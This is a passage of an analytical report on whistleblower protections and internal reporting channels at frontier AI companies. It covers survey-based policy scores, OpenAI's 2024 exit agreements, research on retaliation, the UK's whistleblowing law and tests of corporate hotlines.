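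| Developer | What it had made public by June 2026 | Score, winter 2025 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on RSP violations | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | A statement that staff have protection | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics that mentions whistleblower rules | 0.5 | 0.5 |
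| Mistral | A statement that a policy exists | Not rated | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing found | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing found | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Two of the nine companies had published a dedicated policy for safety concerns, though Anthropic's is partial. Google's code of conduct describes some channels and forbids retaliation, but Google has not published the policy behind it. xAI says its staff are protected if they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. It gave more detail in the Institute's winter survey but did not answer the summer one. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel for users to report problems or suspected fraud, but this does not make clear how an engineer there could raise a safety concern.

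The researchers found no published whistleblowing policy at the two lowest-scoring Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the survey's whistleblowing questions. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation. In 2021, however, an Alibaba employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. She said she did so after the company ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba dismissed her and accused her of spreading false information. The case did not involve AI safety, but staff who remember it may trust the code less.

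Meta's reply to the survey shows that a company can score fairly well before its policy is finished. Meta scored 8 out of 10 for provisions specific to AI safety, up from zero in the winter edition, but said it was still developing a procedure for reports about catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Under that procedure, staff could report anonymously, and every report would eventually reach an internal governance body, the Director of Alignment and Risk and the Chief AI Officer, who leads the work that many of these reports would be about. Asked why its whistleblower policy was not public, Meta answered that all its personnel could read it and that the code of conduct summarised it.

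Meta's recent treatment of a former employee is also hard to reconcile with that score. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in 2025. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The dispute is about a non-disparagement agreement and a book, so it doesn't show how Meta would treat someone who used an internal channel. But an employee deciding whether to report will probably give more weight to this case than to the code of conduct.

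Microsoft's safety framework relies on the company's general reporting channels. Microsoft is not among the nine companies that the Institute grades, but the Institute mentions it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as an example of a large company that is open about its whistleblowing system.

### How much weight can the scores bear?

These scores are more useful for spotting missing features than for ranking the leading companies. The Institute cannot verify companies' survey answers and acknowledges that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. Google's score rests largely on such answers. In 2026 it told the Institute that nothing had changed since the previous year and skipped the rest of the whistleblowing section, yet its score rose from 4.9 to 5.6. Some individual items moved much further. For example, Google's score for confidentiality rose from 2 to 8, while its score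 for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0. If Google's answer was accurate, the researchers must have read the evidence differently in 2026, and differences of less than a point between companies mean very little.

Publishing a policy can also lower a company's score. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute relied on Anthropic's survey answers and gave the company 10 out of 10 for protecting staff who go to the media as a last resort. After Anthropic published its policy, its score for that item fell to zero. The Institute does not explain the change, and other Anthropic policies may contain the protection. Google, whose policy is not public, kept its 10. Anthropic gained points elsewhere by publishing, but accepting private assurances gives cautious legal departments one more reason not to publish.

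A separate comparison of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, which AIWI cites in its campaign material, placed Google among the bottom three for its whistleblowing system. The two studies used different criteria and the Dutch one did not focus on AI, so both may be reasonable. But a lawmaker who looked only at the index would consider Google one of the better examples.

The index also includes letter grades for broader areas from seven outside experts, who can weigh the evidence as they think best. In governance and accountability, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing, they gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. These grades separate the leading companies more clearly than the policy scores do, perhaps because the experts also considered each company's structure and its past treatment of staff. AIWI supported the research on policy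 quality, so the index is not a fully independent check on AIWI's claims about the industry.

### Publishing a policy and publishing results

AIWI began its "Publish Your Policies" campaign on 30 July 2025. OpenAI was then the only frontier company that had published its policy, according to the announcement carried by WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblowing organisations that supported the campaign. By December the campaign had more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics.

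AIWI's *AI Companies* distinguishes three levels of openness, which is the campaign's most useful contribution. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that a policy exists, perhaps with a contact address and a general promise not to retaliate. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including who may report, what they may report, who investigates, how long it takes and what protection reporters get. At Level 2, it publishes evidence of how the system performs, including the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation, the share of reporters who later left the company, and whether staff know about and trust the channel.

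AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by reaching Level 1, because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. This seems right, and good public arguments against it are hard to find. Some of AIWI's evidence for the commercial benefits of whistleblowing systems is weaker. It cites a survey of over 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells reporting channels. The survey found that a third of the companies that had suffered financial damage from misconduct uncovered more than 80% of the damage through their reporting channels.

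A more serious concern about Level 2 is that published figures could reveal who made a report. If a developer with a few thousand staff discloses that it received three reports about severe model risks in a year, and that one led to a delayed release, colleagues may be able to work out who made that report. This doesn't justify publishing nothing, because companies could reduce the risk by publishing ranges, combining several years or giving the full figures to a trusted outside body. In a 2024 study that AIWI cites, 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics about whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports.

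Koch told Transformer that an AI company had sent his group, AIWI, a cease-and-desist letter about the campaign, even though AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately, so nobody can ask for its side, and his is the only public account of the letter. If that account is accurate, a developer used legal pressure against people who had asked it to publish a staff policy, which could discourage its own employees from speaking up.

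### Are companies running a useful experiment?

The previous section set out four conditions for learning from voluntary channels: companies need to try different designs, measure their effects, publish comparable results and have someone with authority collect those results. So far, companies have partly met the first condition and made little visible progress on the others.

The designs differ on who handles reports and on response times. Anthropic sends reports about its safety framework to a senior technical executive and has AI experts among the people who handle them. OpenAI divides responsibility among the board, the legal and compliance department and human resources. Transformer criticised OpenAI's reliance on the legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute. Meta plans to send reports to the leaders of its AI work. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks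 for acknowledging reports within seven days and reporting back within three months, and gave Anthropic zero for both.

Lawmakers can learn from these texts even without evidence of results. OpenAI's deadlines make it hard for a large developer to claim that deadlines are impractical, and Anthropic's arrangements suggest that a company can combine anonymity with technical questioning. The four highest-scoring companies also all received full marks for protecting reports about breaches of their safety frameworks. Under a statute requiring these features, developers would mostly have to do what at least one competitor already claims to do. This is evidence that the features are feasible, but it doesn't show whether staff use them or whether the reports lead to any action.

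Any improvement would be hard to trace to a particular feature, because companies have been changing several things at once. In its February revision, Anthropic added reporting channels, introduced informal inquiries and adapted the policy to a rewritten RSP. SB 53 had taken effect the month before. If Anthropic received twice as many reports in the following year, the cause could be any of these changes or the publicity around the policy. The company might separate some of the effects by asking people who filed reports how they heard about the channel and why they chose it.

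It is harder to judge from outside how companies measure whether their reporting systems work. Anthropic's policy commits it to checking compliance through ongoing monitoring and through internal and external reviews. AIWI described Anthropic as the first frontier developer to commit to this publicly, but had no details of what it would measure. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies zero for tracking effectiveness, for independent certification, and for monitoring retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. The researchers scored missing information as zero, so a company may keep good records that nobody outside has seen. The zeros for monitoring retaliation are still worrying, because a manager who wants to punish a tester can wait until the next pay review, and a company that stopped checking when the investigation closed would miss it.

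AIWI's research is the closest thing to outside measurement. The group interviewed current and former insiders at frontier companies and found that a large share did not know about or understand their employer's whistleblowing system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI's campaign material does not give the number of participants or percentages, and people with complaints may have been more willing to take part. The findings justify a proper survey, but lawmakers should not treat them as an estimate of how many AI staff distrust their channels.

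Such a survey would not be hard to design. The Institute's notes on best practice propose an anonymous staff survey, with a target of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. If every large developer asked the same question each year, lawmakers would have a rough measure of trust that doesn't depend on how many people had something to report. The answers would be more credible if an outside organisation ran the survey and employers never saw individual responses.

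Without such figures, outsiders have to rely on public disputes, which are a poor substitute. The Institute recorded no publicly reported whistleblowing or retaliation incidents at Anthropic, which is as ambiguous as a hotline that receives no reports. Google has more cases on record, but they are hard to interpret too. Google disputes an AI engineer's claim that it unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. In another case, a judge dismissed all three claims by a sales employee who alleged retaliation for reporting a manager.

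As far as the Institute could find, by June 2026 none of the nine developers had published figures on the use and outcomes of its reporting channel, such as the number of reports, how investigations ended and how often people who reported concerns suffered retaliation. Microsoft is a partial exception, since the Institute cites it among companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics. But lawmakers could not use a company-wide total to determine how many reports concerned dangerous models, or what happened to the people who made those reports.

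Anthropic appears to have gone slightly further in private. According to AIWI, the company informally provided information on the use of its whistleblowing system during a review of its RSP with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. AIWI gives no figures and describes the disclosure only as a step that Anthropic could turn into regular reporting. The disclosure does suggest that Anthropic has at least some information on use that it is willing to show an outsider. An external reviewer could do more than count reports. It could read a sample of files, check whether the investigators answered the original concern, and publish a judgement without exposing the people involved. A one-off informal disclosure can't replace such a review, because the company chooses what to share and can decline next time.

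The companies have come least close to meeting the fourth condition, a body with the authority to act on the results. The Institute issues its index twice a year and AIWI assesses published policies, but neither can demand records or write rules. METR depends on developers for access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic helped to found, shares safety information among its members and could in principle agree on a common template for reporting figures, but it is an association of the companies under examination. None of these bodies has the role that the FAA had in the airline programmes.

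The lack of a deadline matters more because voluntary commitments can weaken during the delay. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) interpreted the July index as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. That report concerned promises such as Anthropic's commitment to pause, and the four leading companies' whistleblowing scores rose over the same period. But a channel for reporting breaches of a safety framework is much less useful if the framework contains fewer firm commitments. If a legislature waits for better evidence about reporting channels, the rules they were built to enforce could be much weaker by the time that evidence arrives.

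## Why might legal protection have to come first?

The argument for putting legal protection first is that voluntary policies are hard for employees to enforce. A company that promises not to punish staff for reporting also decides whether it has kept the promise, and an employee who thinks it hasn't usually can't take the company to court over it. Staff know this, so those with the most serious concerns keep quiet. The company then gets little warning of danger, and lawmakers get little evidence of whether the internal reporting channel works, because the reports that would have tested it are never made.

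If that is right, a voluntary period is a poor test of reporting channels, because a hotline can go unused through either fear or bad design. Legal protection would remove some of the fear, making differences between companies' channels easier to interpret.

Company promises are sometimes enforceable. Some US states recognise an implied contract exception to at-will employment, which prevents a dismissal that violates a written or verbal statement implying a contract (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022, *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*). A published promise not to retaliate might be such a statement, although employers often say in their policies that the policies create no contract. A company could also write the promise into every employment agreement, with a fixed payment to the employee if the company breaks it. This commitment would be voluntary but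 enforceable, and would provide much of what a statute would. The protection-first view therefore depends partly on a prediction that few companies will bind themselves in this way.

### What a report could cost

Suppose the tester from the earlier example holds $2 million of equity in the company and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing all of it by reporting. The expected loss is 10% of $2 million, or $200,000. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.

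A voluntary policy works by lowering the chance of retaliation. If the policy would halve that chance from 10% to 5% and the tester trusts it completely, the expected loss falls to $100,000. If the tester thinks managers are as likely to ignore the policy as to follow it, the tester's estimate of the chance is 7.5%, and the expected loss is $150,000. If the company retaliates anyway, the tester gets no compensation under the policy.

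A legal remedy can also reduce how much the tester loses after retaliation. Suppose the tester would have an even chance of winning in court, would recover the full $2 million after a win, and would spend $200,000 on legal costs either way. The average loss would then be $2 million, less $1 million in expected recovery, plus $200,000 in legal costs, or $1.2 million. Ten per cent of that is $120,000. The prospect of a lawsuit may also make the company less likely to retaliate.

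| Situation | Chance of retaliation | Average loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy and no remedy | 10% | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Policy, half trusted | 7.5% | $2,000,000 | $150,000 |
| Policy, fully trusted | 5% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Remedy that doesn't deter the company | 10% | $1,200,000 | $120,000 |
| Remedy that halves the chance of retaliation | 5% | $1,200,000 | $60,000 |
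| Remedy that recovers at most $500,000 and doesn't deter | 10% | $1,950,000 | $195,000 |

In this example, a policy that staff fully trust works better than a legal remedy that companies ignore, so the example doesn't show that legal protection is always more effective. The two can also work together. If a policy and a remedy each halved the chance of retaliation, the expected loss would be $30,000. The tester gains nothing personally from reporting, but someone with a strong conscience might accept that loss. The calculation also understates the fear of retaliation, because most people would rather pay a certain $200,000 than take a 10% chance of losing nearly everything they own.

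The last row shows how much depends on what a court can award. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that a court might treat the value of equity in a private company as speculative. Staff at such companies can often sell their shares only in sales the company organises, which gives the company another way to pressure them. A statute that restored only salary would leave the tester in the example almost as exposed as before.

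The chance of winning may also be much lower than one in two, because the employee has to show that the report led to the punishment. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues considering a report of their own can tell who is right, and some of those colleagues will probably assume she was fired for her objections.

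### OpenAI's exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Under its exit papers, those who refused could lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After journalists reported the terms that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI removed the terms and told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

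In June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They complained that whistleblower protections focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated, and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

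In July 2024 it emerged that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. According to National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, made no exception for reporting securities violations, and made staff waive the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. OpenAI told reporters that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, and it published its whistleblowing policy that October.

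Kokotajlo's case is the main AI example for the protection-first view. It is good evidence that a leading developer used contracts and equity in ways that could silence people, but it is less clear that a ban on retaliation would have helped. OpenAI asked everyone who left to sign the agreement, whether or not they had a concern, so the threat to Kokotajlo's equity was not a response to anything he had reported. He needed a law that voided the agreement or protected vested equity.

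An SEC rule in force since 2011 already barred companies from impeding reports of securities violations to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce confidentiality agreements. If the complaint was accurate, OpenAI's agreements broke that rule for years before anyone outside noticed. The letter's signatories sought action from AI companies, not legislators. They asked the companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms over risk-related criticism, set up an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and independent experts, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. Three of those commitments concern the silencing or punishment of staff, and the other is a reporting channel.

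Both sides can also cite OpenAI's change to its exit terms as evidence. The company made it within weeks, much faster than Congress could have passed a law. But the change depended on leaked documents and a person willing to risk $2 million, and a safety system can't rely on finding such a person each time.

### Agreements that work without a court

A non-disclosure agreement can keep staff quiet even if no court would enforce it, because staff may not know that. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, interviewed specialists for its report *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). Most of them said that overly restrictive or unclear agreements could discourage disclosures, even when the agreements did not legally prevent them.

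The finding rests on interviews with six organisations that help whistleblowers, advise companies on receiving reports or advise them on related employment practices. GAO used "most" to mean at least four of the six. It did not survey employees or measure how many reports such agreements prevent, so the finding is informed testimony that they deter reporting, without an estimate of how much. This effect is still very plausible. An engineer who wants to know whether an agreement is enforceable has to pay a lawyer, and two of the specialists said legal fees are themselves a deterrent. One also said that potential whistleblowers may fear being blacklisted across the industry more than being punished by their own employer. That fear is reasonable in an industry with only a handful of frontier developers, and a lawsuit against one employer does little to ease it.

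The same interviews partly support putting company practice first. Most of the organisations said that accessible channels and confidentiality encourage staff to report, and that leaders need to show they want to hear concerns. Specialists also said that poorly designed channels deter reporting, and one said that some organisations staff them with someone known to retaliate. The law can punish any later retaliation by that person, but the company has to appoint someone else.

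Financial regulation shows how a regulator can act before anyone reports. The SEC can penalise a company for having a silencing agreement, without showing that it silenced anyone. The SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) describes its first such case. The engineering firm KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign statements warning that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without permission. The SEC knew of no instance in which KBR had stopped someone from contacting the agency, but KBR still paid a penalty and changed its wording.

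A case over an agreement that impedes reporting is probably easier to bring than a retaliation case, because the offending words are on paper and nobody has to prove why a manager fired someone. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *GAO Report Highlights Federal Protections for Whistleblowers* reports that from 2011 to November 2024 the SEC brought 32 actions over attempts to impede reporting and only five over retaliation. A comparable rule for AI staff might have dealt with OpenAI's exit agreements before Kokotajlo had to decide whether to sign one, provided that an agency was checking them.

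### Do people report more when retaliation costs them less?

If fear of losing a job keeps staff silent, making job loss less costly should produce more reports. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in unemployment benefits in the United States. The increases were unrelated to whistleblowing, but they made unemployment less costly, including for anyone fired after a complaint. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests the additional complaints had substance. The effects were strongest at firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by their employee relations, internal controls and monitoring.

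*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, an abstract apparently describing an earlier version of the study, estimates that a law that completely eliminated job losses for whistleblowers would increase complaints by 36.9%. The estimate extrapolates from the effect of unemployment benefits to that of a law, and no real law is that effective. The complaints also went to a government agency, so the result is not direct evidence about internal channels. Larger unemployment benefits would also hardly matter to someone with $2 million in equity. But the study isolates the cost of job loss from most other things that affect whistleblowing, and the result is in the direction the protection-first view predicts.

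Reducing danger matters more than increasing the number of complaints, and Johnson and colleagues provide the best test of whether legal protection does so. From the 1970s, courts in one US state after another began to forbid employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. In 1970 only California recognised this kind of exception to at-will employment, and its version then covered a narrower set of actions. By 1990, 42 states recognised one. Johnson and colleagues compared the change in injury rates in states that adopted the exception with the change over the same years in states that had not. Adoption reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11–13%. The effect appeared the year after adoption and lasted for several more years. They estimate that the spread of the exception explains about 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates in this period.

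Employers also complied better with safety regulations after the change, so the fall probably reflects safer workplaces and not just less reporting of injuries. None of this required companies to set up a reporting channel, so it is fairly strong evidence that protection alone can change what employers do.

The large effect came from court decisions that let workers sue for punitive damages, which can be far higher than lost pay. Statutes passed by state legislatures had a weaker and less consistent effect. They clearly reduced injuries only where the penalties were large. A federal ban on retaliation for safety complaints had existed since 1970, but employers faced no fines for violating it. In 1990, fewer than 10% of the government's safety inspectors said that workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

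The exception also worked much better at unionised workplaces, perhaps because unions told workers about their rights and helped them file claims. Most AI staff would need a law firm or charity to do this. Another limit of the comparison with AI is that injured workers know they are hurt, and the exception protected their claims for money as well as their warnings. AI staff have no personal injury claim over a model that might later help someone carry out an attack.

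However, the American Accounting Association's *Emphasizing protections against retaliation inhibits whistleblowing, new research suggests* reports that stressing legal protections can make people less willing to come forward. A likely reason is that a long description of prohibited retaliation reminds readers that their employer might retaliate. This is a reason for companies and regulators to be careful about how they explain legal protections, but it doesn't imply that people would report more without them.

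### How common is retaliation, and against whom?

Supporters of legal protection often say that most retaliation cases involve people who reported internally. The claim comes from Kohn, Petit and colleagues, in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*. They collected published decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts, the two main US laws protecting whistleblowers in finance. In the 102 cases where the record made clear how the employee had reported, 91% had reported only internally, 5% only to the government and 4% both ways. In 18 of the 19 cases where the retaliation was ruled illegal, the employee had reported only internally.

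Kohn and colleagues conclude that internal reporters face higher rates of retaliation. The data don't show this, because they don't include the number of people who reported each way without suffering retaliation. Suppose companies punish 91 of 1,000 employees who report internally and 9 of 60 who go to the government. Internal reporters make up 91% of the victims, but their risk is 9.1%, compared with 15% for those who went to the government. If 300 people had gone to the government and companies had still punished 9 of them, internal reporters would still make up 91% of the victims, but the external risk would be 3% and internal reporting would be the more dangerous choice.

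Published decisions also leave out people who settled, never sued or couldn't afford a lawyer. Kohn is a founding partner of a law firm that represents whistleblowers and so may have an interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make the count wrong. Still, the figure shows that many people who end up in court over retaliation had told only their employer. A law that protects only external reports would not cover them, as happened under Dodd-Frank after the Supreme Court's 2018 *Digital Realty* decision.

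Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) come somewhat closer to the missing number by studying lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue companies that defraud the US government and keep part of the money recovered. About half of the whistleblowers had reported internally first. They were less likely to do so at companies with weaker governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. So employees seem to have some idea of whether their employer's channel is safe. But this sample leaves out everyone who reported internally, got a good response and had no reason to sue.

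In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, the same researchers, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, looked at what happened to up to 1,168 such whistleblowers. Companies fired the employee in more than a third of cases, harassed them in about 16% and demoted them in about 6%. Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. Companies opened an internal investigation in just 6%. These figures come from the whistleblowers' own lawsuits, and people whose employers treated them well would rarely have sued, so the true rate of retaliation after an ordinary internal report must be lower, perhaps much lower.

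The long-term financial losses were smaller than one might expect. Dey and colleagues estimated whistleblowers' income from the neighbourhoods where they lived and found it was 7.3% to 8.6% lower than that of similar colleagues, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, even ten years later. Rank-and-file staff bore most of this loss, while middle and senior managers lost little. Among the 89 whistleblowers with usable career profiles, 52% found a next job at least as good as their old one. An AI researcher with scarce skills might well find another job too, but would lose their unvested equity, and these studies include nothing comparable to losing $2 million in a single day.

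The 30 well-known cases that Beri and Baker examined raise a different problem for the protection-first view. Fear of retaliation discouraged reporting in at least 13 cases, doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 12, and social pressure in at least 14. All these people reported in the end, so the cases can't show what stopped others. But if doubt that anyone will act is about as common as fear of retaliation, a legal right addresses only part of what discourages reporting. The tester also needs to believe that someone will read the report, understand it and be able to stop the release.

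### Does protection make companies improve their channels?

Another argument for putting legal protection first is that companies will improve their internal channels once the law protects people who report. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch write that research shows companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. They cite no source for this claim, just as Koch cited none for the earlier remark to Transformer, and the closest studies measure other things.

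In the KBR case, a regulator directly changed a company's policy, but the case involved only one company and changed a confidentiality statement, not a reporting channel. Not all other companies followed. Nine years later, the SEC reached seven settlements over similar language on a single day in September 2024, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Sayidali and colleagues say that companies keep writing unenforceable agreements because the agreements still work.

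*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) followed companies after employees made allegations against them to the US government. These companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar firms, and the effect lasted at least two years. This is evidence that external reports change conduct, but it doesn't show whether the companies improved their hotlines, became more careful because regulators were watching, or both. Johnson and colleagues also didn't measure the quality of reporting procedures, only injuries and compliance.

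There is good evidence that protection with strong remedies can make companies behave better, but very little evidence that it makes them build better channels. Ganz and Koch's claim may still be true, since companies would rather hear a concern before a regulator does. But a company could respond in easier ways, such as giving fewer people access to evaluation results, so that fewer would have anything to report. A before-and-after comparison of companies' actual policies would be better evidence than any of these studies, but nobody seems to have published one that isolates the effect of a protection law.

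### Britain's long gap

Nothing so far shows that legal protection has to come before a mandate for reporting channels rather than alongside it. Britain is a useful test because it passed a broad protection law in 1998 and never added a general duty on employers to run such channels.

The UK Parliament passed the Public Interest Disclosure Act after a series of disasters, including the Zeebrugge ferry sinking and the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion. Inquiries into several of them found that staff had known of the danger but had been afraid to speak, or had spoken without effect. The Act protects workers in nearly every industry from dismissal and other harm for making a qualifying report, which can concern a danger to anyone's health or safety as well as a breach of law. Compensation has no upper limit, and an agreement not to make a protected report is void. A British tester who reasonably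 believed that a release endangered the public would therefore have a much better claim than one in California had before 2026.

Workers qualify for protection most easily by reporting to their employer. A report to a regulator has to meet a somewhat higher standard, and one to the press a much higher one. This gave employers a reason to set up internal channels, since staff who trusted them would have less reason to report elsewhere. Many large employers and public bodies wrote whistleblowing policies. From 2003, Britain's corporate governance code also had a provision for the audit committees of listed companies to review how staff could raise concerns in confidence, though companies could depart from the code if they explained why. The Act may have encouraged these policies, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the code and other guidance.

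Workers did use the law, bringing roughly 150 whistleblowing claims to employment tribunals in its first year and over 1,700 a year a decade later. But only a few per cent of claims have typically succeeded at a full hearing. Many of the others settled, which can be a good result for the worker. It is often a poor one for everyone else, because the tribunal never hears the case and so makes no finding about what happened. Even when a tribunal does hear a case, it decides whether the employer punished the worker unlawfully and has no power to order anyone to fix the danger.

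Legal protection was not enough in two sectors. One was the National Health Service. After the scandal over patient deaths and neglect at Stafford Hospital, a 2015 review found that many health service staff were still afraid to speak up, more than 15 years after they had gained legal protection for doing so. Hospitals then had to appoint a "guardian" staff could take concerns to.

Banking followed a similar path. In 2013, a parliamentary commission set up after banks manipulated a key interest rate said it was shocked by how many people had ignored misconduct. It wanted banks to have proper channels for reporting misconduct and a board member responsible for them. The two financial regulators published rules in 2015 that took full effect in September 2016. Large banks and insurers had to run a channel open to anyone, make a non-executive director responsible for it, report to the board each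 year, and tell the regulator when they lost a whistleblowing case at a tribunal. The regulators wanted information to reach people who could act on it, a task the 1998 Act had left to employers.

A case at Barclays shows how the two kinds of law differ in practice. In 2016 the bank received anonymous letters criticising a senior hire, and its chief executive, Jes Staley, tried to find out who had written one of them. He failed, so the bank had nobody to punish and nobody could bring a retaliation claim. In 2018 the regulators still fined him £642,430 for his conduct. They could do so because they supervised the people running the bank and, unlike a tribunal, did not need a worker to bring a case.

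The government began a wider review in March 2023, according to Financier Worldwide's *Conducting whistleblowing investigations amid increasing regulatory and press scrutiny*. Research for the review by the consultancy Grant Thornton, which the government published in 2025, found that the Act had raised awareness and encouraged some employers to adopt policies. But whistleblowers still suffered retaliation, and many found tribunals slow, expensive and hard to navigate. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* notes that reforms were still under consideration and that reports to the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two financial regulators, kept rising. More reports could mean greater trust, more misconduct or less faith in internal channels.

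The British record supports a weaker version of the protection-first view. Putting protection first did no obvious damage, and it gave people in every industry a legal claim while policymakers worked out where reporting channels were needed. But company channels did not improve as consistently as expected, and the authorities eventually had to require improvements in health and banking. In a small example from AI, Google DeepMind's London staff have had this protection since the company was founded, but Google has still not published the full policy behind its reporting channels.

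### What a legal right can't do

One objection to putting legal protection first is that a retaliation claim comes after the harm. A tester who reports a problem, loses the job and sues might win two years later, long after the model went into use. Sayidali and colleagues raise a similar objection to the bills they want Congress to pass. The bills would protect a whistleblower against a company that tried to enforce a non-disclosure agreement, but would do little for a researcher still deciding whether to report.

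A right against retaliation can compensate people after they are fired, but it also works through the expectation that courts will enforce it. Johnson and colleagues found a fall in injuries within a year, which can't have come from compensation paid to people already fired. For the right to have this effect in AI, staff need to know about it and companies need to fear it. A court order keeping the employee in the job until the case ended would also help, as would penalties for silencing agreements that nobody has yet tested.

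A right to report to the government is worth little if nobody there understands the report. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of employees at frontier AI companies in which every respondent was either "not confident at all" or "not very confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't say how many people responded, and the unanimous result means little without that number. If ten randomly chosen employees had all answered this way, as many as a quarter of all employees could still plausibly be confident, whereas if a hundred had, the share could hardly be more than 3%. The respondents were probably not a random sample, since people with a complaint about whistleblowing are more likely to answer a survey about it.

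The doubt is still reasonable. Ganz and Koch say that California's government had almost no AI expertise when SB 53 passed, though the state's Attorney General had announced plans to hire an expert. If the tester complains that an evaluation was too easy, an official without that expertise would have to ask the company whether the tester is right. Protecting the tester from punishment also does not oblige any colleagues to investigate the complaint.

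## What happens when the law makes reporting channels compulsory?

When a law requires reporting channels, most large companies set them up, but many of the channels work badly and regulators have seldom checked them. Three jurisdictions have tried this outside AI. The United States has required channels at listed companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires them at private employers with 50 or more workers. Australia has required larger companies to have a written whistleblower policy since 2020. Each jurisdiction banned retaliation in the same law, so their records can't show what a channel mandate would do alone, but they can be used to test the view that one law should both require channels and ban retaliation.

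### Ringing the hotlines

Sarbanes-Oxley requires a company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts and must be independent of its management, to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing. These must include a way for employees to submit concerns confidentially and anonymously. A company without such procedures can lose its stock exchange listing. But the Act sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't specify who should investigate or what the reporter should hear afterwards. A separate section bans retaliation against employees who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, to a colleague with authority to investigate, or to the government.

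For more than a decade, little was known about whether the hotlines worked. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School then tested them, as described in *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), an early version of his study. He randomly selected 250 companies from 685 large and medium-sized listed companies and looked up each hotline, usually in the company's published code of conduct. He rang the phone lines and followed the web links. Over two months he also sent nearly all the companies four written questions, about a possible bribe, delayed invoices, harassment and discrimination. About two weeks after each question he checked for a reply, ignoring automatic ones.

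The published version, *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), found that one company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting. Some phone lines were dead, some links led to the wrong page and some emails bounced. One company's supposedly anonymous hotline accepted messages only from identifiable company email accounts. At another, the employee who answered thought Soltes had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report. The true share is probably higher, because 19 companies kept their hotline details on internal networks where he couldn't test them, but a company with a broken web form may still have had a working phone line.

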